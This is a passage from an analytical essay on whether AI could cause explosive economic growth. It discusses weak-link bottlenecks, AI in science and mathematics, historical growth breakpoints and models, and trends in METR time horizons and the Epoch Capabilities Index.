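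Weak links also delay the explosion when the feedback is strong. In Moore's law everywhere, Φ is about 2.06, and the simple equation dA/dt = kA^Φ would give a singularity after about 23 years. In the full model, the singularity takes about 40 years because the economy first has to work through the tasks machines are worst at.

### Would AI go after the weak links?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that nothing about this model is particularly "AI", and that a growth economist ten years ago would have recognised all its parts. He was responding to an earlier version in which income was 4% above trend in 2040, but his objections apply to the later versions too.

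He points out that in the model an idea improves machines at every task in fixed proportion, while real companies have strong incentives to work on whatever is holding production back. But they have had that incentive for a long time. Building, teaching and nursing are enormous markets, and anyone who doubled productivity in them would have become very rich. The history that Jones and Tonetti fit their model to already includes decades of attempts to do so. The technology may be different now. Benjamin Jones, who is generally cautious about AI and growth, thinks AI could make services such as medical diagnosis and legal work much cheaper, because so much of that work is cognitive.

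Coey also notes that the model has a single stock of ideas, so AI can't improve itself faster than the rest of the economy. This omission is serious because research spending in the model rises only when output does, whereas research effort at AI companies has been growing much faster than the economy. Davidson and colleagues do separate software research from other research, but weak links can still limit growth despite the early singularity in their model. Faster AI research speeds up growth by widening the range of tasks AI can do. If it only makes AI better at tasks it has already taken over, the gains run into the 1/(1 − s) limit.

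Another of Coey's suggestions is to include digital workers, whose numbers an economy can increase through investment. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can already replace people perfectly at any task they are good enough to do. A digital worker would be a machine that became good enough at a great many tasks within a few years, so adding digital workers amounts to assuming much faster automation. Coey also asks what would happen if AI made people better at the bottleneck tasks without replacing them, which would raise growth even where automation stalls. He admits that proposing such extensions is much easier than building them.

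In July 2026, the blogger behind Bayesian Investor responded to a talk by Charles Jones with a forecast of at least 30% growth by 2040. They disagree mostly about robots. The blogger expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker around 2030, while Jones's slower scenario implies a date in the 2040s or later. The blogger also expects that by about 2030 machines will be more productive than people at whichever of Jones's examples are necessary for growth. The data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can apply what they learn in one task to another.

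That last point is a good one, and historical data can't answer it, however carefully it is used. The best reply is that forecasters have been too optimistic about automating physical work before. Jones notes in his slides that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after they completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in 2005. Even once one robot can do a worker's job, hundreds of millions more would have to be built. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, 30% growth requires the number of tasks done by people to halve in under four years, about ten times as fast as it has fallen since 1950. A robot as good as a person in 2030 would make that conceivable by 2040, but factories would have to expand extremely quickly.

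Bayesian Investor also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and expects them to be things like energy after 2030. This goes too far, since a shortage of electricity limits output for the same reason a shortage of nurses does, and a low σ makes either one worse. But the kind of weak link matters a great deal, because an economy can build more power stations, perhaps with the help of robots, while investment can't quickly increase the number of adults. A shortage of equipment slows growth until the equipment is built, which may take years but is unlikely to take several decades.

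Some of the work left to people may not be a weak link. According to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo distinguishes essential work, which growth depends on, from accessory work, which it doesn't. He suggests that growth may not depend on much of what people now do for a living, and that machines may never take that work over, Fortune (2026) reports. Professional sport, for example, could stay entirely human without slowing factory production. If Restrepo is right, counting the tasks that machines can't do overstates how much those tasks will slow growth. But people may spend more and more on human company and care as everything else gets cheap. GDP gives the most weight to what people spend the most on, so measured growth could then slow even while the production of goods grows explosively.

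### Bottlenecks in the laboratory

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, extends the weak-link argument from the economy to research in fields outside AI, such as cancer treatment. He argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly progress depends on the remaining tasks.

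Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor found signs that science and invention behave like a harmonic average, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 1/2. Suppose productivity starts at 1 in every research task and then becomes infinite in half of them. The arithmetic average would be infinite, but the harmonic average would only double, to 2.

An AI system that is fairly good at nearly every task can raise overall productivity more than one that is perfect at half of them. If a system triples productivity in 90% of tasks and does nothing for the other 10%, the harmonic average rises from 1 to 1/(0.9/3 + 0.1), or 2.5. If a system makes productivity infinite in half the tasks and does nothing for the rest, the average rises only to 2.

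AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, solved a problem that had occupied biologists for decades and earned its developers a Nobel Prize. But predicting a protein's shape is only an early step in designing a drug. Researchers still have to find a molecule that acts on the protein and test it in cells, animals and people. Jones doesn't expect AlphaFold to make researchers discover cancer drugs anywhere near ten times faster. GNoME, another DeepMind system, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists knew before, but someone still has to find out whether each one is useful.

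Earlier tools followed the same pattern. Telescopes are far better than the naked eye, yet astronomers are still puzzled by dark matter. Statistical software does in seconds what would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but Jones sees no sign that it made economics advance ten times faster. He admits that progress in economics is hard to measure, so this is more an impression than a finding. Both fields might also have slowed down without the new tools.

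AI might do more than earlier instruments because, unlike them, it addresses the limits of specialisation. Jones's research shows that scientists have to specialise more narrowly as knowledge accumulates, and that their work has less impact when they move away from what they know. That penalty has grown since the 1970s. A model trained on the literature of every field doesn't have to specialise in the same way. In the volume that Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek introduce, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan argue that algorithms could change how scientists form hypotheses, for example by making a researcher's hunch testable. This might speed up discovery in ways that a fixed list of research tasks doesn't capture.

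How much AI helps will vary between fields. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, consider human judgement indispensable where data are sparse. Better hypotheses reduce the number of experiments needed, because fewer fail. But they can't shorten a five-year clinical trial to one year, and after the trial a new drug still needs approval from a regulator and doctors willing to prescribe it.

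### Mathematics needs no laboratory

A mathematician can go from a conjecture to a proof without waiting for anything in the physical world. A computer can also check a proof written in a suitable formal language. Mathematics is therefore a useful test of what happens when almost all the essential steps are within AI's reach.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026). The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each (Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which refuted a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. An Anthropic model had found the core algorithm with no human input. A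 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November after more than 160 years of attempts.

These results fit Benjamin Jones's framework well. When AI could do only some of the steps, such as calculating or searching for examples, mathematics advanced at roughly its old pace. Once it could do nearly all of them, progress jumped within months. A better model alone can't produce the same jump in laboratory sciences, because they have to wait for processes in cells, patients and furnaces. AI research lies in between, because its experiments run on computers but need scarce chips.

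Checking results matters as much as producing them quickly. Jones warns that a system that is right 98% of the time may still ruin a research project, because a single mistake can be enough to make it fail, as with a rocket. In mathematics, proof-checking software can catch such mistakes. The Xena Project (2026) reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code that a computer can check. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after their release because of a sign error. Biologists have no equivalent program for finding out overnight whether a drug works.

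Even in mathematics, human review remains a weak link. In October, the main server on which mathematicians and physicists post new papers limited each author to two a month because its moderators could not keep up. Submissions still rose to a record that month, Times Higher Education (2026) reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*. Software can confirm that a proof is valid, but mathematicians still have to read it to decide whether it matters and what to do with it.

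## What do past breaks in economic growth tell us?

Nobody has observed an economy in which machines do most of the research, so growth models of AI depend heavily on assumptions. Economic history provides rougher evidence, because growth has sped up enormously before. If that was one long acceleration, another speed-up would be a return to the historical pattern. But if growth rose in a few separate jumps, or only one, another jump could come soon or might never happen.

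### Twelve thousand years of growth

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) puts the world's output in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars, or about $400 for each of 4 million people. By 2019 output had doubled about fifteen and a half times, to $73.6 trillion. The early doublings probably took thousands of years each, while the latest took 19 years.

Until about 1800, output grew mainly because population did. Most people lived barely above subsistence, and a better way of growing wheat eventually led to more people rather than richer ones. Then income per person began to rise too. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, collected rough annual growth rates:

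| Year | Countries with data | Growth per person | Population growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 2 | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| 1825 | 7 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 1905 | 29 | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| 1995 | More than 100 | 2.0% | 1.4% |

The figure for 1750 is very crude, and the sample changes from row to row. The later rows also include countries that were catching up with richer ones, and poorer countries can catch up faster than the leaders can invent new things.

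Growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating long ago. Jones's slides show that average income in the United States has risen by about 2% a year since 1880. His earlier paper, *Growth Over the Very Long Run*, estimates that American income per person in the late 1990s was perhaps ten times its level 125 years before. If the official statistics understate growth by one percentage point a year, the true increase was more than thirtyfold.

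### How to find a breakpoint

A breakpoint is the date of a lasting change in the growth rate. To look for one, a statistician fits a single growth rate to the whole series, then fits two rates, one before and one after a given year, trying every possible year. The best candidate is the year where a break improves the fit most. Some year will come out best by luck even if there was no break, so the improvement has to be larger to count as evidence than it would for a year chosen in advance.

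Bayesian versions of the method give a probability for each possible break date. *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (2026) applies one to the prehistoric population of northern South America. It estimates that the population grew by about 0.8% per century for over 9,000 years, then by about 11% per century after a break some 3,600 years ago. The 95% interval for the date of the break is less than 500 years wide.

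The method assumes exactly one break, so it would find one even in a smooth curve. Suppose growth rises evenly from 1% to 2% over a century. A model with two rates will put a break in the middle, with 1.25% before it and 1.75% after, although nothing special happened that year. Long-lasting shocks can also create false breaks, since a plague can push a series off course for generations.

Even with perfect dates, there would be very few events to learn from. Roodman counts at least two marked accelerations, around the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Two in 12,000 years suggests roughly a 2% chance of another in any given century. But people try more things in a bigger economy, so perhaps we should count doublings of output instead of years. There have been two accelerations in fifteen and a half doublings. At today's pace of about five doublings a century, that gives about a 50% chance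 of another in the next century.

The historical record doesn't show which clock to use. Both estimates are also very uncertain because they rest on only two events, and there could easily have been one or five. If accelerations arrive at random, the 95% range is 0.2% to 6% per century on the first clock and 8% to 91% on the second. A confident forecast would therefore have to come from a theory of why growth accelerates.

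### More people, more ideas

In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues proposed that the human population grows faster as it gets larger, because people copy each other's innovations. They fitted the equation for acceleration, dA/dt = kA^(1+ε), to two thousand years of population estimates. The fitted curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

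Michael Kremer, the economist behind the O-ring model, gave the idea an economic mechanism in 1993. More people have more ideas, so technology A improves at a rate proportional to population L:

growth of A = kL

Better technology produces more food, and more food means more people. Land is fixed, so crowding lowers income per person. Let income per person be A/L^c, where c measures how strongly crowding hurts. If population always grows until income is back at subsistence, L^c has to rise in step with A. Population therefore grows 1/c times as fast as technology:

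growth of L = (k/c)L

Kremer tested the hypothesis that doubling the population doubles its growth rate (ε = 1), using population estimates from a million years ago to 1960. According to Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Kremer estimated ε at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11.

Roodman's own paper uses output instead of population and adds random shocks. Growth in the model still tends to rise with the size of the economy, but a plague or a lucky invention can change the economy's later path. In simulations that start in 10,000 BCE, half the histories explode by 1527. One explodes before 3000 BCE, and some still haven't by 5000 CE.

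Roodman estimates ε at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes 68% as long. Starting from output in 2019, the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years, and its probability that growth never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite. He thinks the result shows that the economy is unstable and may either collapse or grow very fast, most plausibly because of AI. When he added natural resources that growth uses up to the model, the simulated explosion turned into a crash.

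The 10⁶⁹ figure depends on the model being right, and Roodman's own test gives reasons to doubt it. He repeatedly fitted the model to the data before a given year and then forecast output in that year. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, and all four values since 1990 were low relative to the forecasts. He concludes that the 19th century broke with the past, even though his model has acceleration built in.

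The recent misses are worse than they may sound. In the equation, the time left before the singularity is 1/(ε × growth rate). Without the random shocks, a singularity in 2047 would require growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019 and nearly 9% by 2026, but the world economy grows by about 3%. If growth began accelerating again now from 3%, at Roodman's ε, it would reach 30% around 2080 and the singularity would come around 2087. The 2047 date therefore assumes that the economy first returns to a path it left decades ago.

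### Separate eras

The economist Robin Hanson interprets much the same history as a series of eras, each with its own constant growth rate. In Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the world economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and is moving towards doubling every 6.3 years under industry. A faster way of producing starts small, keeps growing at its own speed and eventually dominates the economy. Farming, for example, spread for several thousand years before it changed the world's growth rate.

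The economy grew 246 times as fast in the farming era as in the hunting era, and it grows 144 times as fast in the industrial era as it did in the farming era. Hanson adds an earlier era, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. The hunting economy grew 152 times as fast as those brains. If growth speeds up by one of these three ratios in the next era, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

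Hanson calls this a "remarkably precise estimate", but its precision comes from the assumptions. Brain size isn't economic output, so only two of the ratios compare economies. The 6.3-year doubling time is also a projection. It implies growth of about 12% a year, which the world economy has never come near. In the model, this is because the shift from farming to industry is still going on. In *The Great Cycle Rule*, Hanson uses rounder doubling times of 250,000 years, 1,000 years and 15 years. The same arithmetic gives new doubling times of about 3 to 12 weeks.

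His estimates of timing are even less precise. If the industrial era had ended after as much growth as one of the two eras before it, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he predicts that within about a century the economy will start doubling every month or faster, and that the transition will take less than five years.

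Hanson's eras fit the data much better than a smooth acceleration does, with an average error of 1.7% compared with 10%. But his model has eight adjustable numbers and the smooth curve has at most three, so his model would fit better even if there had been no eras. Forecasting is a fairer test. Fitted only to data up to 1900, his preferred version predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the following century, but it actually grew 37-fold. A simpler version, which adds four exponential curves together, predicted 35-fold growth, but one of its four eras has no obvious historical meaning.

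### The trouble with ancient data

All these models depend on guesses about how many people lived thousands of years ago. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures are among the most widely used, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The estimates of output are no better, because the economic historian Brad De Long calculated them from population using a rule that links population growth to income. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth in De Long's series rises roughly in line with the size of the economy. This finding isn't independent support for Kremer, since both start from much the same population figures.

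As far as Garfinkel (2020) could tell in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also looked at archaeological datasets that he believes economists had not analysed before, and the most reliable of these fitted a steady acceleration rather badly. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel thinks a single transition explains that rise at least as well as a trend going back to the first farmers.

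A single bad estimate of population in the Roman period could create an apparent acceleration in growth between prehistory and the Middle Ages. In Hanson's farming era, growth was about 0.08% a year. If the estimate of population in the year 1 is too low by a factor of 1.5, the calculated growth rate for the next 1,500 years is too high by 0.03 percentage points, more than a third of Hanson's figure.

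One commenter on Garfinkel's essay accepts this but argues that throwing out bad data removes evidence for acceleration without adding any against it, so we should fall back on whichever theory was more plausible before. The commenter prefers smooth acceleration because it needs fewer assumptions, and because growth since 1500, where the data are good, rose over several centuries instead of jumping. In another comment, Roodman objects that the essay mostly tests whether ε equals 1, although any value above zero leads to a singularity, including his own estimate of 0.55.

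Roodman is right about the mathematics, but a lower ε is harder to tell apart from zero in noisy data. The rise since 1500 does little to help us choose between the theories, because a single transition that took three or four centuries to spread from England to the rest of the world would produce the same gradual rise in world growth.

### When growth began in England

England has some of the best records for that period. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) uses them to estimate productivity from 1250 to 1870. Wages alone are a poor guide to productivity, because plagues raised them by making workers scarce. Between 1300 and 1450, the population fell by half and real wages rose a lot. Then the population recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels. If technology had improved in the meantime, the same number of workers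 should have earned more.

To quantify this, Bouscasse and colleagues needed to know how strongly crowding lowers wages, which is the c in Kremer's mechanism. They estimated c at 0.70 by comparing wages and population just before and after the Black Death of 1348, which had nothing to do with productivity. Halving the population therefore raises wages by about 62%. Any change in wages that population can't explain is a change in productivity.

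"When Did Growth Begin?" finds that productivity in England did not grow before 1600, then grew about 2% per *decade* from 1600 to 1800 and about 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. Growth thus seems to have begun well before the steam engine, and before the 17th-century political upheavals that many historians credit with starting it.

The date of the first break is less certain than the headline finding suggests. In a simple version of the model, the most likely decade is the 1600s, but the chance that the break came before 1640 is only 59%, rising to 73% for before 1680. The researchers also fixed the second break at 1810 in advance instead of estimating it from the data.

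The estimated size of the industrial break also depends on the model. In the simple version, productivity growth jumps from 4% to 19% per decade around 1810. The fuller version accounts for land becoming less important as coal replaced energy from fields and forests, and the jump shrinks to 2% to 5%. Much of the jump in the simple version therefore came from the economy escaping a bottleneck, its dependence on land, rather than from a sudden burst of invention.

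These results make a single sharp break in 1800 hard to defend, at least for England, but they don't rule out Kremer's slow acceleration. World population grew by about 0.6% per decade between 1200 and 1500. With c at 0.70, that implies productivity growth of 0.4% per decade. The estimate for England before 1600 is zero, but its 95% interval runs from −1% to 2%, so even in the best-documented country, the evidence is too imprecise to distinguish zero growth from the 0.4% that Kremer's theory requires.

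### Why the acceleration stopped

Kremer's loop depends on extra output leading to extra people, which stopped happening in the 20th century. Women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, although the world had become far richer. Demographers call the shift to small families the demographic transition. The economist Oded Galor argues that it happened mainly because better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

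With that link cut, technology can still raise output, but more output no longer leads to more people who have ideas. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this explains both the acceleration over 10,000 years and the steady growth of the last 150 years. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he adds that there was no reason for growth to rise after 1880, because when ideas get harder to find, the population must grow just to keep economic growth steady.

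But the theory fits the United States poorly. Population growth there fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person barely changed. Roodman takes this as a sign that economists have no natural explanation for steady growth, and that it may be a temporary phase. The usual answer is that growth depends on the number of researchers, not the number of people, and that America put a rising share of its population into research and also used ideas from abroad. That is reasonable, but the share can't rise forever, so if this answer is right, growth should eventually slow unless something else supplies researchers.

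### Would AI restart the loop?

AI could make growth accelerate again, because more output can buy more chips, which can run more AI researchers, whose ideas raise output further. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the theory behind this deserves some trust because it fits several facts. It explains why growth accelerated when food limited population, why it stopped accelerating as population growth slowed, and why no leading economy has sustained growth much above 3%, roughly the fastest that human populations grow.

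The fit is worse once we put in modern numbers. Kremer's version leaves out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Jones's equation includes it:

growth of A = kL^λ/A^β

If population settles at subsistence, L is proportional to A^(1/c). Substituting this in makes the growth of A proportional to A^(λ/c − β). Growth accelerates only if that exponent is positive, which means λ/β > c, or:

r > c

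The Black Death gives a c of 0.70. Estimates of r for the modern American economy are around 0.3, and the highest mentioned so far is 0.6. With these numbers, growth in the old farming economy should have slowed down, but it sped up. Garfinkel noticed a similar problem with Kremer's model, which may no longer predict acceleration if we set one of its main parameters using more recent data. Perhaps ideas were easier to find in the past, crowding did less harm outside England, or people have been wrong about what caused the acceleration.

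This is a problem for the claim that AI would restore an old pattern, but much less of one for the claim that AI would accelerate growth. In the condition r > c, c is the weight of whatever can't grow, which in a farming economy was land. If machines did all production and research, the only fixed inputs would be natural resources, which earn less than 5% of income today. The condition would then be roughly r > 0.05, and every estimate of r is well above that. The loop could therefore accelerate with machines even if it never did with people.

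A feedback loop through AI would also run much faster than the one through population. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that when real incomes doubled in England, population growth rose by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and that the population took more than a century to recover half of its losses from a plague. A child also needs about twenty years to become a researcher, whereas the capacity of the world's AI chips has recently been doubling in less than a year.

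The low threshold applies only if machines do *everything*, because any essential work left to people would be a fixed input like land, with a weight far above 5%. We can't infer from history whether AI will get that far, because no earlier technology has come close.

### A century and a half at 2%

American growth has stayed at 2% since 1880, even though electricity, engines, semiconductors, the internet and smartphones each changed daily life. People often cite this as evidence against AI speeding up growth. Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing. If so, AI may be the latest such invention and hold growth at 2% for a while longer. He calls this view pessimistic but possible.

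An invention that doubles income over 50 years, about the time that electricity and computers each took to change the economy, adds 1.4 percentage points a year to growth. After 50 years it adds nothing. An economy that relies on such inventions needs a new one each time the last one fades, just to stay where it is. AI could be as important as electricity and still leave no trace in the growth rate. (Weak links are another reason why a spectacular technology may do little for growth, and the two explanations are compatible.)

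This is good evidence against assuming that an impressive technology must raise growth. It is weaker evidence about AI in particular, because five inventions is a small sample. Even if every such invention had a 45% chance of lastingly raising the growth rate, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of the five did.

The main reply is that none of the five replaced researchers. Electricity gave scientists better laboratories, and computers took over their calculations, but people still had to decide what to study and interpret the results. In the idea-based theory, these tools made each researcher more productive but didn't make it possible to turn economic output into more researchers. AI could make that possible if it can do a researcher's whole job.

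The strength of this reply depends on how sharp the difference is. If AI takes over research one task at a time, as computers did with arithmetic, the record of 2% growth is a fairly good guide until only the last few tasks remain. It stops being a guide once a company can add an AI researcher as easily as it buys a server.

### What to expect from AI on each reading

| Reading of the past | What it implies for AI |
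|---|---|
| One long acceleration, interrupted when families became smaller | AI reconnects output to the supply of researchers, and growth rises again, gradually at first |
| Separate eras | The economy may jump within a few years to doubling in weeks or months |
| A single transition around the Industrial Revolution | The past gives no reason to expect another, so the case has to rest on what AI can do |
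| Great inventions needed to sustain 2% | AI keeps growth near 2%, and without it growth would slow |

Most of these views are compatible for roughly the next decade. Even if Garfinkel's criticism is entirely right, AI could still cause explosive growth, because the condition for a machine economy doesn't depend on ancient data. Roodman's curve also allows for decades of slow progress, since growth takes about 54 years to rise from 3% to 30% with his ε. That figure is probably a poor guide to AI in either direction, because ε measures the strength of feedback in an economy of farmers, workers and inventors, and an economy of machines would have a different ε.

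The readings differ most in how much warning they imply. On a smooth path, growth of 5% and then 8% would come years before growth of 30%. In Hanson's picture, the new way of producing is a small sector growing at its own rate long before it affects overall growth. If such a sector made up 1% of the world economy and doubled every year, it would add about one percentage point to growth, which could easily be mistaken for a good year. A little over three years later, it would make up 10% of the economy and add ten points.

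## Is a new break visible yet?

A break that began in AI research should appear first in what AI systems can do and only later in the national accounts. The two most widely used measures of capability show a clear speed-up since 2024, but there has been no comparable speed-up in economic growth.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures an AI system's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using 170 tasks, nearly all related to software. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the file that probably contains a password. One of the longest, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours. They timed skilled people on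 most of the tasks, then gave the same tasks to 13 AI models released between 2019 and 2025.

For each model, they fitted a curve relating the probability of success, p, to the human time, t:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α measures the model's ability, and β measures how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of t at which p = 1/2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Horizons for 80% success were about one-fifth as long but grew at a similar rate.

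The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and AI usually finishes much faster. The system averages about 50% success on tasks of that length, but its success rate varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

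METR has since changed its tasks twice, because too few were still hard for the models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. That revision alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. The larger set was soon too easy as well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results on new, harder tasks, with public models now reaching horizons of up to 27 hours.

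| Published | Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months |
| January 2026 | 228 | Since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| January 2026 | 228 | Since 2024 | 2.9 months |
| November 2026 | New, harder set | Latest trend | 3.6 months |

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Overstating every human time by the same factor raises all the horizons but does not change their growth rate. The growth rate would be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to more able people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

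A bigger problem is that multiplying the human time by the same factor doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models crossed that easier range between 2023, when GPT-4 was at about 4 minutes, and early 2025. Part of the speed-up in those years may therefore reflect the choice of tasks. This can't explain the pace from 2025 onwards, because the leading models were already past that range.

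### From software tasks to other work

Time horizons depend heavily on the kind of work. METR (2026) found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when a model uses a computer by looking at the screen. The November update also included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

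*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

Some of that gap may depend on whose working time is used to measure task length. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A job that takes an employee one hour could therefore count as a ten-hour task when timed with an outsider. But a fixed difference like that can't explain Naam's other finding, that the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in the extrapolations. If that continues, the benchmark trend will become a worse guide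 to how much of a company's research AI can do.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, using a method from educational testing. If some students take an easy exam, others take a hard one, and enough take both, a statistician can put all of them on one scale. The ECI does the same for AI models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

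On a scale like this, a straight line already represents a kind of exponential progress, because each extra point multiplies the odds of answering a given question correctly by the same factor. So a steady rise in the ECI is more like the time horizon doubling at regular intervals than growing by a fixed number of minutes each year.

Epoch AI first analyzed data going back to December 2021 and found a breakpoint in April 2024. The best models gained about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 a year after it. Epoch AI later divided the models by type instead of by date. The best reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have gained 14 points a year since the first of them appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for the best models without that ability.

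In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, as Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. The trend line predicted a top score of about 168 on the release date, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164 to 174. The new record was therefore about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of that interval. It was also 11.5 points above the best score in June, while the largest five-month gain among earlier reasoning models was about 9 points.

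One high score could be luck, since about one model in twenty should land above the interval even if the trend hasn't changed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it a week later, which makes luck less likely. But both companies train their models for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain, so the second score is only partly independent of the first. Two or three more records above the line would be much better evidence that the trend has steepened again.

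### One jump or continuing acceleration

Doubling times that keep shrinking would lead to a singularity, while a single move to a faster exponential would not. A couple of years of data are hardly enough to distinguish the two.

Suppose the time horizon starts at one hour. On the first path it doubles every 4 months. On the second, the first doubling takes 5.1 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Both reach 64 hours after two years.

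| Months | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 12 | 8 hours | 5.8 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 64 hours |
| 30 | 181 hours | 329 hours |
| 36 | 512 hours | About 2,900 hours |
| 48 | About 4,100 hours | About 80 million hours |

In the first two years, the paths differ by at most a factor of 1.4. METR estimates that a single horizon measurement could be off by about a factor of 2 in either direction, though comparisons between models are somewhat more accurate. An observer at month 24 could not tell which path the data were following, even though the second path reaches its singularity 27 months later.

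Analysts have had this difficulty with the real data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to the time horizons and finds that they match the past equally well. But the curves give different dates for when AI will complete tasks that would take a person 125 years. The 95% interval is mid-2031 to late 2033 if growth is exponential, and mid-2028 to early 2032 on one of the accelerating curves.

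Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to the ECI, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and an index built from unusual programming problems, and judged each curve by how well it predicted data left out of the fitting. One curve was hyperbolic, which means it becomes infinite at a finite date. Progress on the first three measures had sped up, and two straight lines described it best, with a steeper line for reasoning models than for the rest. That favours a single jump in the rate of progress, but several accelerating curves did almost as well. The programming index showed no speed-up. Its tests allow only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in training.

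METR's doubling times fall from seven months to 4.3 and then to 2.9 as the starting date gets later. Either continuing acceleration or a single jump in 2024 could produce this pattern, because each later starting date leaves out more of the slow years. Estimates for separate periods are more informative. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025. METR's latest figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days. These doubling times get shorter, but the first two come from the old tasks and the last from the new ones, and changing the tasks has already moved the estimate by a fifth.

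### Faster progress without self-improvement

Even if AI progress clearly accelerated, the cause might not be AI improving itself. Progress also speeds up when companies use more computing power, and they have been adding a lot more every year.

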